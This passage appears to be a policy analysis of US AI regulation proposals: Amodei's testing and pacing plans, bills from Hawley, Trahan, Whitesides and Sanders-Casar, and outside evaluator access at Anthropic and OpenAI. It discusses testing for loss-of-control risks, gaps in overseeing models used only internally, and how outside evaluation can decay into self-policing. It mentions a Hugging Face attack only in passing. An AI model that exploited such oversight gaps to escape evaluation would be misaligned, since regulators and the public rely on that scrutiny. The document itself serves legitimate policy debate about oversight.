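Amodei favours rules modelled on the FAA. He sets them out in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he complains that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions can respond. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block an unsafe release.

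Similar ideas are already in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models. Companies that deployed one without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would total $365 million a year, which is little compared with what leading companies spend on computing, so it might not deter them on its own. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, instead describes safety frameworks for frontier developers and independent organisations to verify them.

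The Sanders-Casar bill also requires federal approval before public deployment, so its sponsors and many of their critics agree on much of the permanent system. They disagree about whether to stop development while the government builds that system and whether to ban superintelligence permanently.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a serious weakness in controlling only releases. OpenAI was using those agents internally, so a regulator with power only over public releases could not have stopped them. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, makes a similar point, that AI companies' most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. The bill, which he introduced with the Republican Pat Harrigan, would monitor how well such systems can do AI research by themselves but would not forbid such research.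 The Sanders-Casar bill is stronger on internal use than any of these alternatives. Critics could borrow that part without accepting the permanent ban, by requiring approval before a company uses a much more capable model in its own research.

The FAA's record also shows how outside testing can turn into self-policing. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, partly because they knew the aircraft better. The gap in expertise between AI companies and their regulators is even wider.

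### Amodei's pacing plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes slowing AI models' improvement in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. He does not want to halt training and expects that progress "will still seem fast".

In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. This access matters for the other two steps because nobody can enforce a limit on development without knowing what a company is doing. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and wants governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

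Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently but must accept redactions of confidential information and may be asked to delay publication. Both arrangements are considerably better than taking a company's word, and they partly answer the criticism that the industry evaluates itself.

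Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but AI evaluators lack bank supervisors' legal powers and can only report what they find. Even legal powers may not be enough. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough to get those weaknesses fixed.

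The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obvious difficulty is competition law, since regulators usually punish competitors who agree to hold back their products. The voluntary versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme have the same problem. A law that set the limits, or exempted safety agreements, would remove this problem.

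In the third step, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Until they reach such agreements, China could carry on as before, so any limit in the second step can delay American development by no more than the American lead.

Sanders says that people racing towards a cliff "don't just ease up on the gas pedal". Whether slowing down is enough depends on how close the danger is. In September, Amodei himself put it six to twelve months away, but Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei suggests would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. If both figures are roughly right, Amodei's plan needs much tighter limits on progress than any he has yet specified.

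The complaint about self-policing is justified for now, because Anthropic gave evaluators access voluntarily and no federal law would stop another company from refusing. The complaint would be much weaker if Congress required companies to accept evaluators and gave a regulator the power to act on their reports. Amodei wants that requirement for his competitors, and his testing proposal would give a regulator some of that power.

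A ban with no chance of passing would also leave the race running, as defenders of the milder plans can reply, and the Sanders-Casar bill faces long odds. But Hawley, a Republican, introduced his much more modest testing bill in September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no debate on the Senate floor.
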